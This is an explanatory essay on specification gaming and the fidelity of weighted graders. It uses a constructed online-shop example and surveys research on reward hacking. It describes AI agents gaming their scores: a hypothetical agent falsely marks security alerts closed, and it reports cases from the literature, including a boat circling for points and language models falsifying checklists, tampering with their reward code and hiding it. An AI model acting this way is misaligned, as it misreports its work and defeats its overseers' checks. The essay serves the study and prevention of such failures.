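# Specification gaming and the fidelity of weighted graders in simulated environments

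## What a weighted grader is and how it can miss its purpose

A weighted grader is a program that scores an artificial agent's behaviour on several dimensions, such as security, revenue and efficiency, and adds the results into one number. Developers use these graders in simulated environments, such as a game, a model of road traffic or an imitation company, where an AI system can act on a copy instead of the real thing. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise the number during training, and people use the number to compare and choose between finished agents during evaluation. In both cases, the number is a proxy for something the designers care about and cannot easily measure directly, and sometimes it is a poor proxy. An agent can earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

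### Agents, graders and weights

The agent is whatever acts in the environment. At each step it receives some information about the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment changes. This repeats until the run ends. The agent's policy is its overall way of choosing actions. For example, a price cut on day 12 is an action, and the policy determines when the agent cuts prices and by how much.

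Many agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Training does not push the robot towards anything the reward leaves out. Researchers in this field usually call the grader a reward function, but developers can also grade a finished agent without training it on the score.

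A weighted grader scores a run by computing a subscore for each dimension, usually between 0 and 1, multiplying each subscore by a weight, and adding the products. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for OpenEnv, a framework for building simulated environments, describes a ready-made component for this called WeightedSum. It takes a list of subscores and a list of weights that must sum to 1. In the tutorial's example, which grades an agent that writes code, the share of tests passed has weight 0.7 and style has weight 0.3. The style subscore is 1 if the code never contains three line breaks in a row, and 0.6 if it does. This is a toy measure of style, but most graders also rely on some proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality they are meant to assess.

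### A constructed example: the online shop

Take a constructed case. An agent runs an online shop for 30 simulated days, and a grader computes three subscores at the end.

- Security, *s*, is the share of alerts from a security scanner that have the status "closed".
- Revenue, *r*, is sales divided by $100,000, with a cap of 1.
- Efficiency, *e*, is 1 minus spending divided by $10,000.

The score is 0.4*s* + 0.4*r* + 0.2*e*. Three policies produce these results:

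| Policy | *s* | *r* | *e* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does the job | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| B: neglects security | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C: marks alerts closed, fixes nothing | 1.0 (reported) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Policy A deals with nine alerts in ten, sells $70,000 worth of goods and spends $6,000. Policy B leaves seven alerts in ten open, sells at least $100,000 and spends $1,000. Policy C has the same sales and spending as B, but it marks every alert "closed" without fixing the holes in the shop's software.

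Suppose the designers want a shop that is safe and makes money. They would rank A first and C last, because C matches B on sales and spending but has repaired even less. The grader ranks C first by a wide margin. It is therefore not a faithful grader, which, roughly speaking, ranks the policies an agent can reach by how well they meet the designers' goal.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and Policy C fits this definition.

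Most writers on the subject cite a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game whose aim, as most people understand it, is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

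Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can learn similar behaviour. For Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained models in a series of environments that each offered a chance to cheat. Models that had learned to flatter users went on to alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete, which is very nearly what policy C does. Because Anthropic built those environments to reward dishonesty, the result is evidence that models can learn to be dishonest and take it further, but it does not show how often they do so in ordinary use. Dharna and colleagues mostly excluded staged demonstrations and collected behaviour that had surprised researchers working on something else. Their 26 accounts include agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to feign success. They think large models trained on internet data have not solved the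 problem and can make it worse.

An agent can also disappoint because it is incompetent, rather than because it is gaming its score. An incompetent agent leaves alerts open, sells little and spends a lot, so it does badly on the goal and the grader correctly gives it a low score. Better training would help that agent but not policy C, whose score is already close to the maximum. This is why Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the way the task is specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They point out that gaming like the boat's is a good sign if one only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score.

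Tampering with the scoring machinery is harder to separate from specification gaming. Anthropic uses the term reward tampering for a model that has access to its own code and alters its training process to increase its reward, and classes this as a more troubling form of specification gaming. At the end of the same series of environments, the model could edit the code that set its reward. It did so in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and hid what it had done in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a hidden scratchpad for its plans.

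In the shop, policy C writes false entries into a record that the grader reads, but it doesn't alter the grader. Changing the 0.4 in the formula to 4, or overwriting the stored score, would be tampering. Keeping the grader's code out of the agent's reach prevents tampering, but it cannot prevent policy C, because closing alerts is part of the agent's job. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task, and they accept that assumption for a sandboxed simulator. It fails there too if the simulator gives the agent access to the files that the score depends on, as Anthropic's deliberately did.

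An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good score, which researchers often call goal misgeneralisation. If the shop's security measure were sound, and the alerts in every training shop came from outdated plug-ins, an agent might learn to update plug-ins and earn a high, deserved security subscore. In a new shop where the alerts come from weak passwords, it would keep updating plug-ins, the holes would stay open, and the score would correctly drop. Rewriting the grader would not fix this, but training the agent on more varied shops might.

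### Goodhart's law

The general worry predates these systems. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each country chose the measure of the money supply that had been most steadily related to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, recalls this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the phrase. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and had not expected anyone to take it seriously.

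Most people now quote the version of Goodhart's law from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship, she had examination results in mind.

Both sentences are too strong if read as laws. A measure can stay useful after it becomes a target, depending on what the measure is and how much optimisation pressure it is under, meaning how hard somebody or something pursues the score. The shop example still shows how a measure can fail. Across a hundred shops run by people with no stake in the figure, the share of closed alerts may well be a decent guide to security, but an agent whose score depends on that share has an easier way to raise it than improving security.

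### Four faults

The shop's grader could be bad in at least four ways, and each needs a different repair.

**Wrong weights.** Policy A beats policy B by 0.02, because B loses 0.24 to A on security and gains 0.12 on revenue and 0.10 on efficiency. Moving 0.05 of weight from security to revenue changes the formula to 0.35*s* + 0.45*r* + 0.2*e* and puts B ahead, 0.735 to 0.71, even though the measures and the formula's shape stay the same. Whether the original weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are wrong depends on how the designers judge the two policies. If they consider B nearly as good as A, the weights need no correction, but if they find B appalling, the grader scores it too close to A.

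**The combining rule can be wrong.** In a weighted sum, a surplus on one dimension can always make up for a shortfall on another. A shop with no security and perfect marks elsewhere still scores 0.6. Suppose the designers consider a shop below some minimum level of security worthless, however much it sells. No set of weights can express that. A shop just below the minimum, with full revenue and efficiency, would have to rank under a shop just above it with neither. But when their security levels are close enough, the other terms decide the ranking, unless their weights are zero. The designers need a gate, a condition that sets the score to zero unless a subscore reaches a threshold. Hugging Face documents a ready-made component for gating alongside the weighted sum. With a security threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.9, policy B drops to zero and policy A keeps its 0.72.

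**A wrong measure.** Policy C passes any such gate because its reported security is 1.0. It also beats A under every set of weights, because its reported subscores are higher on all three dimensions. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, C scores 0.99 and A scores 0.83. So a designer who responds to insecure winning agents by giving security more weight will not stop C from beating A. The problem is what *s* measures. If the grader counted the share of alerts whose cause the agent had fixed, C's security would be 0, its score would be 0.58, and it would come last.

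Published cases of this fault are easy to find. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They also describe a simulated hand that was rewarded when human judges thought it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

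A weighted grader can miss its purpose because it lacks a dimension. If policy A starts to describe its goods falsely and its sales rise from $70,000 to $100,000 as a result, its score goes up by 0.12, to 0.84. This can happen even if the measures of security, revenue and efficiency are accurate, the weights are well chosen and the combining rule is right, because no term in the score concerns the treatment of customers. A missing dimension is mathematically equivalent to one with weight zero, but in practice a designer who rereads the grader can reconsider a weight but won't find a dimension that nobody thought of. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about false assumptions in task design, which are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

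It is not always clear whether a grader uses a wrong measure or is missing a dimension. In the boat race, the points could be described as a poor measure of racing, or as a fair measure of hitting targets in a grader that lacked a term for finishing. The first description suggests replacing the points, and the second suggests adding a term for finishing. Either change might have worked.

### The taxonomy of Pan and colleagues

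A published classification covers many of the same faults. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately faulty graders for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control in a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each faulty grader, or proxy reward, with a true reward, which they used to check the trained agent. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward. The researchers sorted the faults into three kinds and illustrated each with a traffic example.

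Misweighting occurs when the proxy includes the same goals as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, if the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters because of carbon emissions, a proxy that puts too little weight on acceleration penalises emissions too little.

In an ontological misspecification, the proxy and the true reward use different criteria to capture the same concept. Congestion, for example, could mean a long average commute or a low average speed. If some cars wait forever on a slip road without slowing other traffic, the average speed can stay high while their passengers never get to work. Policy C exploits a fault of this kind, in which closed alerts stand in for fixed ones.

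Scope misspecification concerns where and when the grader measures. A city that monitors speeds only on highways, because monitoring every road is too expensive, might push congestion onto local streets. The shop's 30-day limit could create a similar problem, since an agent could put off all maintenance until day 31 and be graded on the savings but not the consequences. A scanner that covered the storefront but not the payment server would also leave out part of what matters. Of the four faults, this one belongs with wrong measures, because the grader may measure the right quantity but over too small a domain.

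A wrong combining rule doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds. It resembles misweighting, since a gate does in a sense make security more important, but misweighting suggests a repair by better weights, and no weights can reproduce a strict minimum. Missing dimensions fit somewhat awkwardly under "ontological". Pan and colleagues give that label to a COVID proxy that covers health and economic costs but ignores political cost, although the two remaining terms are hardly another way of capturing political cost. They also give it to a Riverraid proxy with an added penalty for shooting, which the true reward did not contain. "Ontological" therefore covers terms that the designer has swapped, dropped or added. That is convenient enough for cataloguing experiments but too coarse for repairing a grader, because a designer can find a bad measure by inspecting the terms in the formula but can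 find a missing one only by going back to the goal.

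## Stating the intended goal and choosing a test of fidelity

Designers can check the grader against the goal only if someone has written the goal down separately. If 0.4*s* + 0.4*r* + 0.2*e* is the only statement of what the shop is for, policy C is the best policy by definition.

### Writing the goal down

A useful statement of the goal describes outcomes, in units that owe nothing to the grader, and it can include quantities that the grader cannot observe. In the constructed shop, suppose the owners want money and treat the risk of a break-in as a cost:

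value = sales − spending − expected breach loss

We assume that a breach costs $500,000, that the goods cost the shop nothing, and that the probability of a breach is 0.29 − 0.3*f*, where *f* is the share of alerts the agent has truly fixed. The probability is zero when *f* is above about 0.97, where the formula would go negative. Policies B and C sell exactly $100,000 of goods.

| Policy | *f* | Breach probability | Sales − spending | Expected breach loss | Value | Score |
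|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.02 | $64,000 | $10,000 | $54,000 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | $99,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 0.29 | $99,000 | $145,000 | −$46,000 | 0.98 |

The goal ranks the policies A, B, C. The grader ranks them C, A, B.

The formula uses the expected loss because a single run is a poor guide. Policy B avoids a breach in four runs out of five and nets $99,000 in each of them, well above anything A earns, so an owner who judged by one run would usually prefer B. The formula also uses true fixes instead of closed alerts. The shop's records don't show *f*, which is presumably why it isn't in the score, but the designers need it only for enough runs to check the grader.

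A written goal can leave out the same things as the grader. This goal also has no term for the treatment of customers, so the false descriptions that would raise policy A's score would also raise its value under the goal, to $84,000. Someone who starts from security, revenue and efficiency will tend to restate those three in dollars. It is better to start from the people the shop affects and ask what each of them could lose.

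### Four tests of fidelity

With a goal on paper, there are several things one could ask of the grader. From strictest to loosest:

1. The grader and the goal rank all possible policies in the same order.
2. They rank the policies within the agent's reach in the same order.
3. They pick the same best policy within reach.
4. The grader's best policy within reach is worth at most a stated amount less than the goal's best.

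Ties aside, a grader that passes one of these tests also passes every looser one. The shop's grader fails all four if A, B and C are achievable, unless the owners can tolerate losing the $100,000 difference between A and C.

The result depends heavily on which policies the agent can follow. Suppose the shop's software keeps each alert open until a new scan confirms the repair, which rules out policy C. Suppose also that two more honest policies are available. A thrifty variant of A fixes eight alerts in ten, sells $70,000 and spends $3,000, so it scores 0.74 and is worth $42,000. A cautious policy fixes seven alerts in ten, sells $50,000 and spends $6,000, so it scores 0.56 and is worth $4,000.

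| Within reach | Same ranking? | Same best policy? | Loss at the grader's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | no | no | $100,000 |
| A, B | yes | yes | $0 |
| A, B, cautious shop | no | yes | $0 |
| A, B, thrifty variant | no | no | $12,000 |

The grader still fails the first test in every row, since C remains a possible policy even when this agent cannot carry it out.

Which test to use depends on what the score is for. Someone who trains one agent very hard and then deploys it cares mostly about the last column. Someone who compares finished agents needs the ranking to hold among the agents entered. If those are B and the cautious shop, it doesn't help that the grader would have ranked A correctly. Training that stops early also leaves the agent somewhere below the top of the ranking, so the order there matters too.

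Most people don't need an exact ranking, though. A more practical standard, used from here on, is to call a grader faithful if, among the policies within the agent's reach, it never ranks one above another that is worth more by over a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of $15,000, the shop's grader is faithful in the last three rows and unfaithful in the first. The standard's weakness is that it depends on knowing which policies are within reach. Nobody has a list of everything a capable agent can do, and OpenAI's team did not anticipate the lagoon strategy.

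*STARC* (2023) also turns the bounded-loss test into a measurement by defining a family of distances between reward functions. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use one of these distances in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking, then measure the angle between the results, treated as vectors. Computing such a distance requires both rewards as functions of every state and action, and these are easy to specify in a small grid world but much harder in a simulated shop.

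### Unhackable pairs

The first formal definition of reward hacking is a version of the ranking test. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take an environment, a set of policies, and two reward functions, one of which can be the grader and the other the goal. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under each, with later rewards discounted. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

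J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. So an unhackable grader never reverses the goal's order, although it may tie policies that the goal separates, or separate policies that the goal ties. A grader that gives every run the same score is therefore unhackable, but it is also useless. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward function trivial, and call two reward functions equivalent if they rank policies in the same order. They ask whether a pair can be unhackable when neither function is trivial and the two are not equivalent.

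Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, no two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other unless they are equivalent. This follows from Theorem 1 of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking", which states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. An open set is, roughly, a policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities.

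The reason is geometrical. Describe a policy by its visit counts, that is, how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of the visit counts, so each reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and in an open set that step is always available. Only two kinds of pair escape. Either both functions rise in the same direction, and then they rank everything alike, or one of them is flat. (The shop pays out its score once, at the end, but it fits this scheme if the state includes the running totals.)

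The shop example shows how randomness causes the trouble. Add a third policy that does nothing for 30 days, which scores 0.2 and is worth −$145,000. The grader and the goal both rank A first, B second and idling last. Now let the agent choose at random on day 1, running A with probability 0.9 and idling otherwise. On average this lottery scores 0.668 and is worth $34,100, while B scores 0.70 and is worth −$1,000. The grader therefore ranks B above the lottery, and the goal ranks the lottery above B. This happens because the gaps between policies differ in proportion, with A ahead of B by only 0.02 in score but by $55,000 in value. A policy that depends only on the current state can't carry the result of the draw forward, so the proof for such policies takes more work, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same result.

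Considering only good policies does not help, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best contains an open set. The same is true of the set of almost deterministic policies. Restricting the policies to a finite set, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, does help. By Theorem 2, for any reward function and any finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in their visit counts, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. To see why, suppose the first reward function is changed gradually until it reverses some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, it must give the two policies equal value, and at that point it differs from the original without contradicting it. Because the policies are separate points, the change can stop at this tie before any pair is reversed. *Imperfect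 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used without stating, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward function can only rise in one direction, rise in the other or stay flat, so every tie is a tie between all the policies.

Theorem 2 guarantees that some such grader exists, but not that a particular designer has found it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a grader that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same grader is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, truly worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. A designer therefore can't tell whether the grader is hackable from its weights alone.

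The shop's grader is hackable by this definition, and A and C are enough to prove it. Once lotteries count, it would still be hackable without C. Given sound measures, the weights would have to match the value function's proportions exactly for the grader to be unhackable. The next section covers this requirement.

Critics usually say this definition demands too much, and Skalse and colleagues partly agree, calling it "arguably too strict". It counts reversals of a few cents and reversals that no training process would find. It is also symmetric, so an excellent policy with a low score makes the pair hackable, just as a terrible policy with a high score does. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some tolerance, as the $15,000 standard does. They also stress that a hackable pair may never be hacked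 in practice. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that, under this definition, a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. Their objection is fair for the set of all stochastic policies, but it leaves out the result for finite sets.

### Correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw and colleagues start with how people choose a proxy. A designer imagines a normal range of behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with the goal across that range. For example, in traffic with ordinary human drivers, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. The paper's definition has two parts, both tied to a reference policy that represents this normal behaviour.

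- A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does this.

Requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward excludes absurd cases, such as training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward. The outcome would be bad, but nobody would say the agent had hacked a proxy. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold, so a mediocre result does not automatically count as hacking.

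Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments: the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators from Pan and colleagues, a language model trained on a learned model of human preferences, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and unrestrained training on the proxy lowered the true reward below the reference policy's level. In traffic it fell from −2,280 to −57,380, and in glucose control from −72,600 to −599,000. Most of these environments were already known for reward hacking, so the experiment shows that the definition fits familiar cases but gives little evidence of how it handles disputed ones.

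For the shop, the reference can be a human manager who runs it like A half the time and like B the other half. The definition samples single states and actions, but the shop pays out only once, so this example uses whole runs instead. Score and value rise together across the manager's runs, and the average value is $26,500. C scores highest but is worth −$46,000, less than the manager's average, so the grader is hackable on Laidlaw's definition too. The two definitions disagree when the software blocks C and the agent can choose only among A, B and the thrifty variant. The thrifty variant then scores highest and is worth $42,000. The grader is still hackable on Skalse's definition, because A is better and scores less. On Laidlaw's there is no hacking, because the owners are better off than they were with the manager. Most owners would probably prefer Laidlaw's definition here.

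The weakness is the choice of reference. Suppose the manager had idled nine times in ten and otherwise run the shop like A. Score and value would still rise together, but the average value would be −$125,100, so policy C would count as an improvement. C would be better financially, but an owner who discovered the false entries would hardly call the grader sound.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, identify another gap in the definition, which lets the proxy and the true reward differ without limit in states the reference policy never visits. Hard optimisation may take an agent to those states. Laidlaw and colleagues regard the same freedom as an advantage, because real proxies do differ greatly from the goal in unusual states. I think both are right about different uses of the definition. It describes how a reasonable-looking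 proxy fails, but a designer cannot take a high correlation as evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different threshold. Its baseline is the best result a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the designer's goal, and it defines catastrophes as results below a threshold set at or under that baseline. This suits an energy grid that people already run well, where an agent that does nothing does no harm. In the shop, idling costs $145,000 in expectation, and if an uninformed agent could do no better than that, C would be well above the threshold.

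### When the designers have no settled exchange rates

All of this assumes that the owners know what a breach would cost them and how much they would mind, but many designers don't. A team asked how much revenue it would give up to have one more alert in ten fixed may have no answer, or may give three different numbers. One could object that in such a case there is no fact for the weights to match, and "unfaithful" only means that somebody dislikes the result.

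*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are always incomplete because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting costs money, and a court cannot verify some of the things they care about. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these causes in reward design and call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

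An incomplete contract can still be broken. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box she carries across a room and does not mention a vase that later appears in her path. She walks around the vase because the contract has implied terms, which courts, custom and her reputation supply. Policy C breaks an implied term of the same kind. The owners can know that they did not want false entries in the alert log without deciding how to weigh security against revenue. The worker can consult the norms around her, but a robot rewarded only for each box it carries gets the same reward whether or not the vase survives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

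A further lesson comes from the economics of jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that the car does not need. The garage may do better with a weaker incentive for completed repairs. A statement of the goal should therefore include the things that nobody can measure, because the right weight on revenue in a grader depends partly on how pursuing revenue affects them.

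Some open questions about exchange rates don't affect the ranking. Suppose the owners agree only that a breach would cost between $200,000 and $1,000,000. If *L* is the loss from a breach, A is worth $64,000 − 0.02*L*, B is worth $99,000 − 0.20*L*, and C is worth $99,000 − 0.29*L*. A beats B whenever *L* is above about $194,000, and B beats C if a breach costs anything at all. The order A, B, C holds across the whole range, so the grader is wrong to put C first. The cautious shop, however, beats B only if *L* is above about $458,000. The owners' range does not settle that comparison, so a grader can rank those two either way without being unfaithful.

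Designers who know a goal only as a range can therefore require the grader to match the comparisons that come out the same way across the whole range. Those who cannot give even a range can often still say which of two runs they prefer. For this, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking with a reward function's ranking and also works with partial rankings. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a version that subtracts the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree from the number on which they agree and, if there are no ties, divides by the number of pairs. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The shop's grader agrees with the goal about A and B but not about the other two pairs, so it scores −0.33. If the owners can say only that A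 is better than each of the others, it scores 0. The coefficient ignores how much each mistake costs, so it cannot replace a tolerance in dollars.

Another option is to train for the worst case. Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as an unknown member of a set and look for the policy whose worst result across that set is best. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, which is similar to the situation of a designer who trusts the subscores but not the weights. Among the shop's policies, this approach would select A. Even if a breach costs $1,000,000, A is worth $44,000, while B is worth −$101,000. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and when a team disagrees, planning for the worst case makes the choice depend on the views of the member who fears breaches most.

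So the objection holds for only some comparisons. Where the range doesn't settle the order, there is no correct order until the owners choose one, and whoever sets the weights makes that choice for them, perhaps without noticing.

### What the goal is inside a simulation

The value function counts a breach as a real loss, although a simulated shop contains nothing real to steal. If the 30 simulated days contain no attacks, B and C each clear $99,000 and A clears $64,000. If the goal is to play the simulation well within its rules, A's time on security is then wasted, and C is as good as any policy in the table. If the goal is the conduct we would want from an agent running a real shop, C is the worst of the three. Designers have to state which goal they intend, because the same grader can be tolerable for one and useless for the other.

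One way to decide is to write down the claim the score is supposed to support. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needed that capability to earn it, whether or not the agent broke a rule. In one task they audited, an agent had to construct an efficient sorting network. It submitted an optimal design that was already public, showed no sign of having searched for one itself, and received full marks. Reusing a public design is a sensible way to get a sorting network, but the score is then no evidence that the agent can discover one. Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. For policy C that is 0.98 minus 0.58, or 0.40, if the agent would otherwise have behaved the same.

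Training makes the choice more important, because the agent may carry its habits out of the simulation. Skalse and colleagues consider a designer who specifies a narrow task and hopes that the agent will also respect broader human values. "Run this simulated shop profitably" is one such task. If we treat the narrow reward as a proxy for those values, Theorem 1 applies and the pair is hackable, although they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

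A simulator that behaves differently from the world can rank policies wrongly even when the designer has the outside world in mind and the grader matches the goal exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart to Theorem 1 for such simulators. On any policy set that contains an open set, if neither the simulator nor reality makes all policies equal, and the two do not rank them identically, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper also gives a formula for how large such a reversal can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and an effective horizon of 30 steps, a policy can earn at most 30. If the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by up to one percentage point, the formula allows one policy to lead another by about 6.7 in the simulator and trail it by about 6.7 in reality. This is the worst case, and a typical simulator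 may do much better, but keeping the error at each step small does not guarantee that the ranking will hold in reality.

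## Working out what the weights say and what they do

The weights in a weighted sum set exchange rates between its dimensions: how much of one makes up for a given loss in another. In the constructed shop, closing ten more alerts in every hundred, making an extra $10,000 in sales, and cutting spending by $2,000 each raise the score by 0.04. An agent that gains one of these and loses another ends up with the score it started with. Designers rarely write these rates down, but they can always work them out from the weights and the definitions of the subscores, and then compare them with the goal.

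### Exchange rates

In the shop's grader, $10,000 of sales and $2,000 of savings each add 0.04 to the score, so a dollar saved counts as much as five dollars of sales. This strange rate could arise without anyone intending it, because the grader divides sales by $100,000 and spending by $10,000 but gives revenue only twice the weight of efficiency.

The owners' value function has exchange rates too. Sales are $100,000*r* and spending is $10,000(1 − *e*), so with *f* as the share of alerts truly fixed, the function becomes

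value = 150,000*f* + 100,000*r* + 10,000*e* − 155,000

The constant at the end is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect their ranking. The other three numbers add up to 260,000, and dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.58 for security, 0.38 for revenue and 0.04 for efficiency.

| Trade | Rate under the grader | Rate under the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points of alerts, in sales | $10,000 | $15,000 |
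| 10 points of alerts, in spending | $2,000 | $15,000 |
| $1 of spending saved, in sales | $5 | $1 |

Revenue's weight of 0.4 is nearly right, but security's is too low and efficiency's is about five times too high. As a result, the thrifty variant of policy A outscores A by 0.74 to 0.72, although it saves the owners $3,000 and loses them $15,000 by leaving another 10% of alerts unfixed. Under the grader's weights, the $3,000 saving is enough to offset a drop of 15 percentage points in alerts fixed, and the variant's drop is only 10.

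With the new weights, and with *f* in place of the closed alerts, A scores 0.80, the thrifty variant 0.76, the cautious shop 0.61, B 0.59 and C 0.42, which matches the order of their values. Lotteries between policies are also ranked correctly, because the score is now (value + $155,000) / $260,000. Differences in score are therefore exactly proportional to differences in value, as an unhackable grader requires once random policies count.

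In practice, the match doesn't have to be exact. Rounded to two decimals and multiplied by $260,000, the new weights put the full range of security at $150,800, revenue at $98,800 and efficiency at $10,400. The errors are $800, $1,200 and $400. As long as *f* stays below 0.97, where the value formula is linear, the rounded grader can't rank one policy above another that is worth over $2,400 more. This is within the owners' tolerance of $15,000, so the weights are good enough. The original weights, scaled so that revenue is correct, put security at $100,000 and efficiency at $50,000, for a total error of $90,000.

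It also helps to know how far the weights can change before the ranking of two policies reverses. With efficiency's weight fixed at 0.2, policy A leads B only while security's weight is above about 0.38. When security's weight is 0.3, B leads by 0.77 to 0.70.

Policy C still wins under every set of positive weights. Applying the goal's own weights to the reported alerts raises its score from 0.98 to nearly 1. If one policy is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on one, positive weights cannot reverse their order, so designers should look at the subscores before they argue about weights.

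### Why a weight needs a range

A weight of 0.4 for revenue can be interpreted only if one knows that a subscore of 1 stands for $100,000. Suppose a developer notices that good agents keep hitting the cap and redefines *r* as sales divided by $200,000. The weights are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but an extra dollar of sales now adds half as much to the score, and ten points of alerts make up for $20,000 of sales. To keep the old exchange rates, the developer would have to double revenue's weight and rescale, which gives roughly 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14.

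People who set weights by asking how important each dimension is will miss this. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call the results importance weights and object that the question behind them is not properly defined. Whether security is more important than revenue, for example, depends on the amounts being compared, since surely fixing every alert is worth more than one extra sale and doubling sales is worth more than fixing one extra alert.

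The standard remedy comes from multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. In the passage that Parnell and Trainor quote, the decision-maker imagines every attribute at its worst level and chooses which to raise to its best. These choices give swing weights, which measure the value of each swing from worst to best. For the shop, the procedure works as follows.

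1. Fix a worst and a best level for each dimension. Here the owners choose 30 to 90 percent of alerts fixed, $50,000 to $100,000 of sales, and $6,000 down to $1,000 of spending.
2. Imagine a shop at the worst level on all three.
3. Ask which single dimension the owners would move to its best level if they could move only one. They choose security, which saves them $90,000 in expected losses, and that swing gets 100 points.
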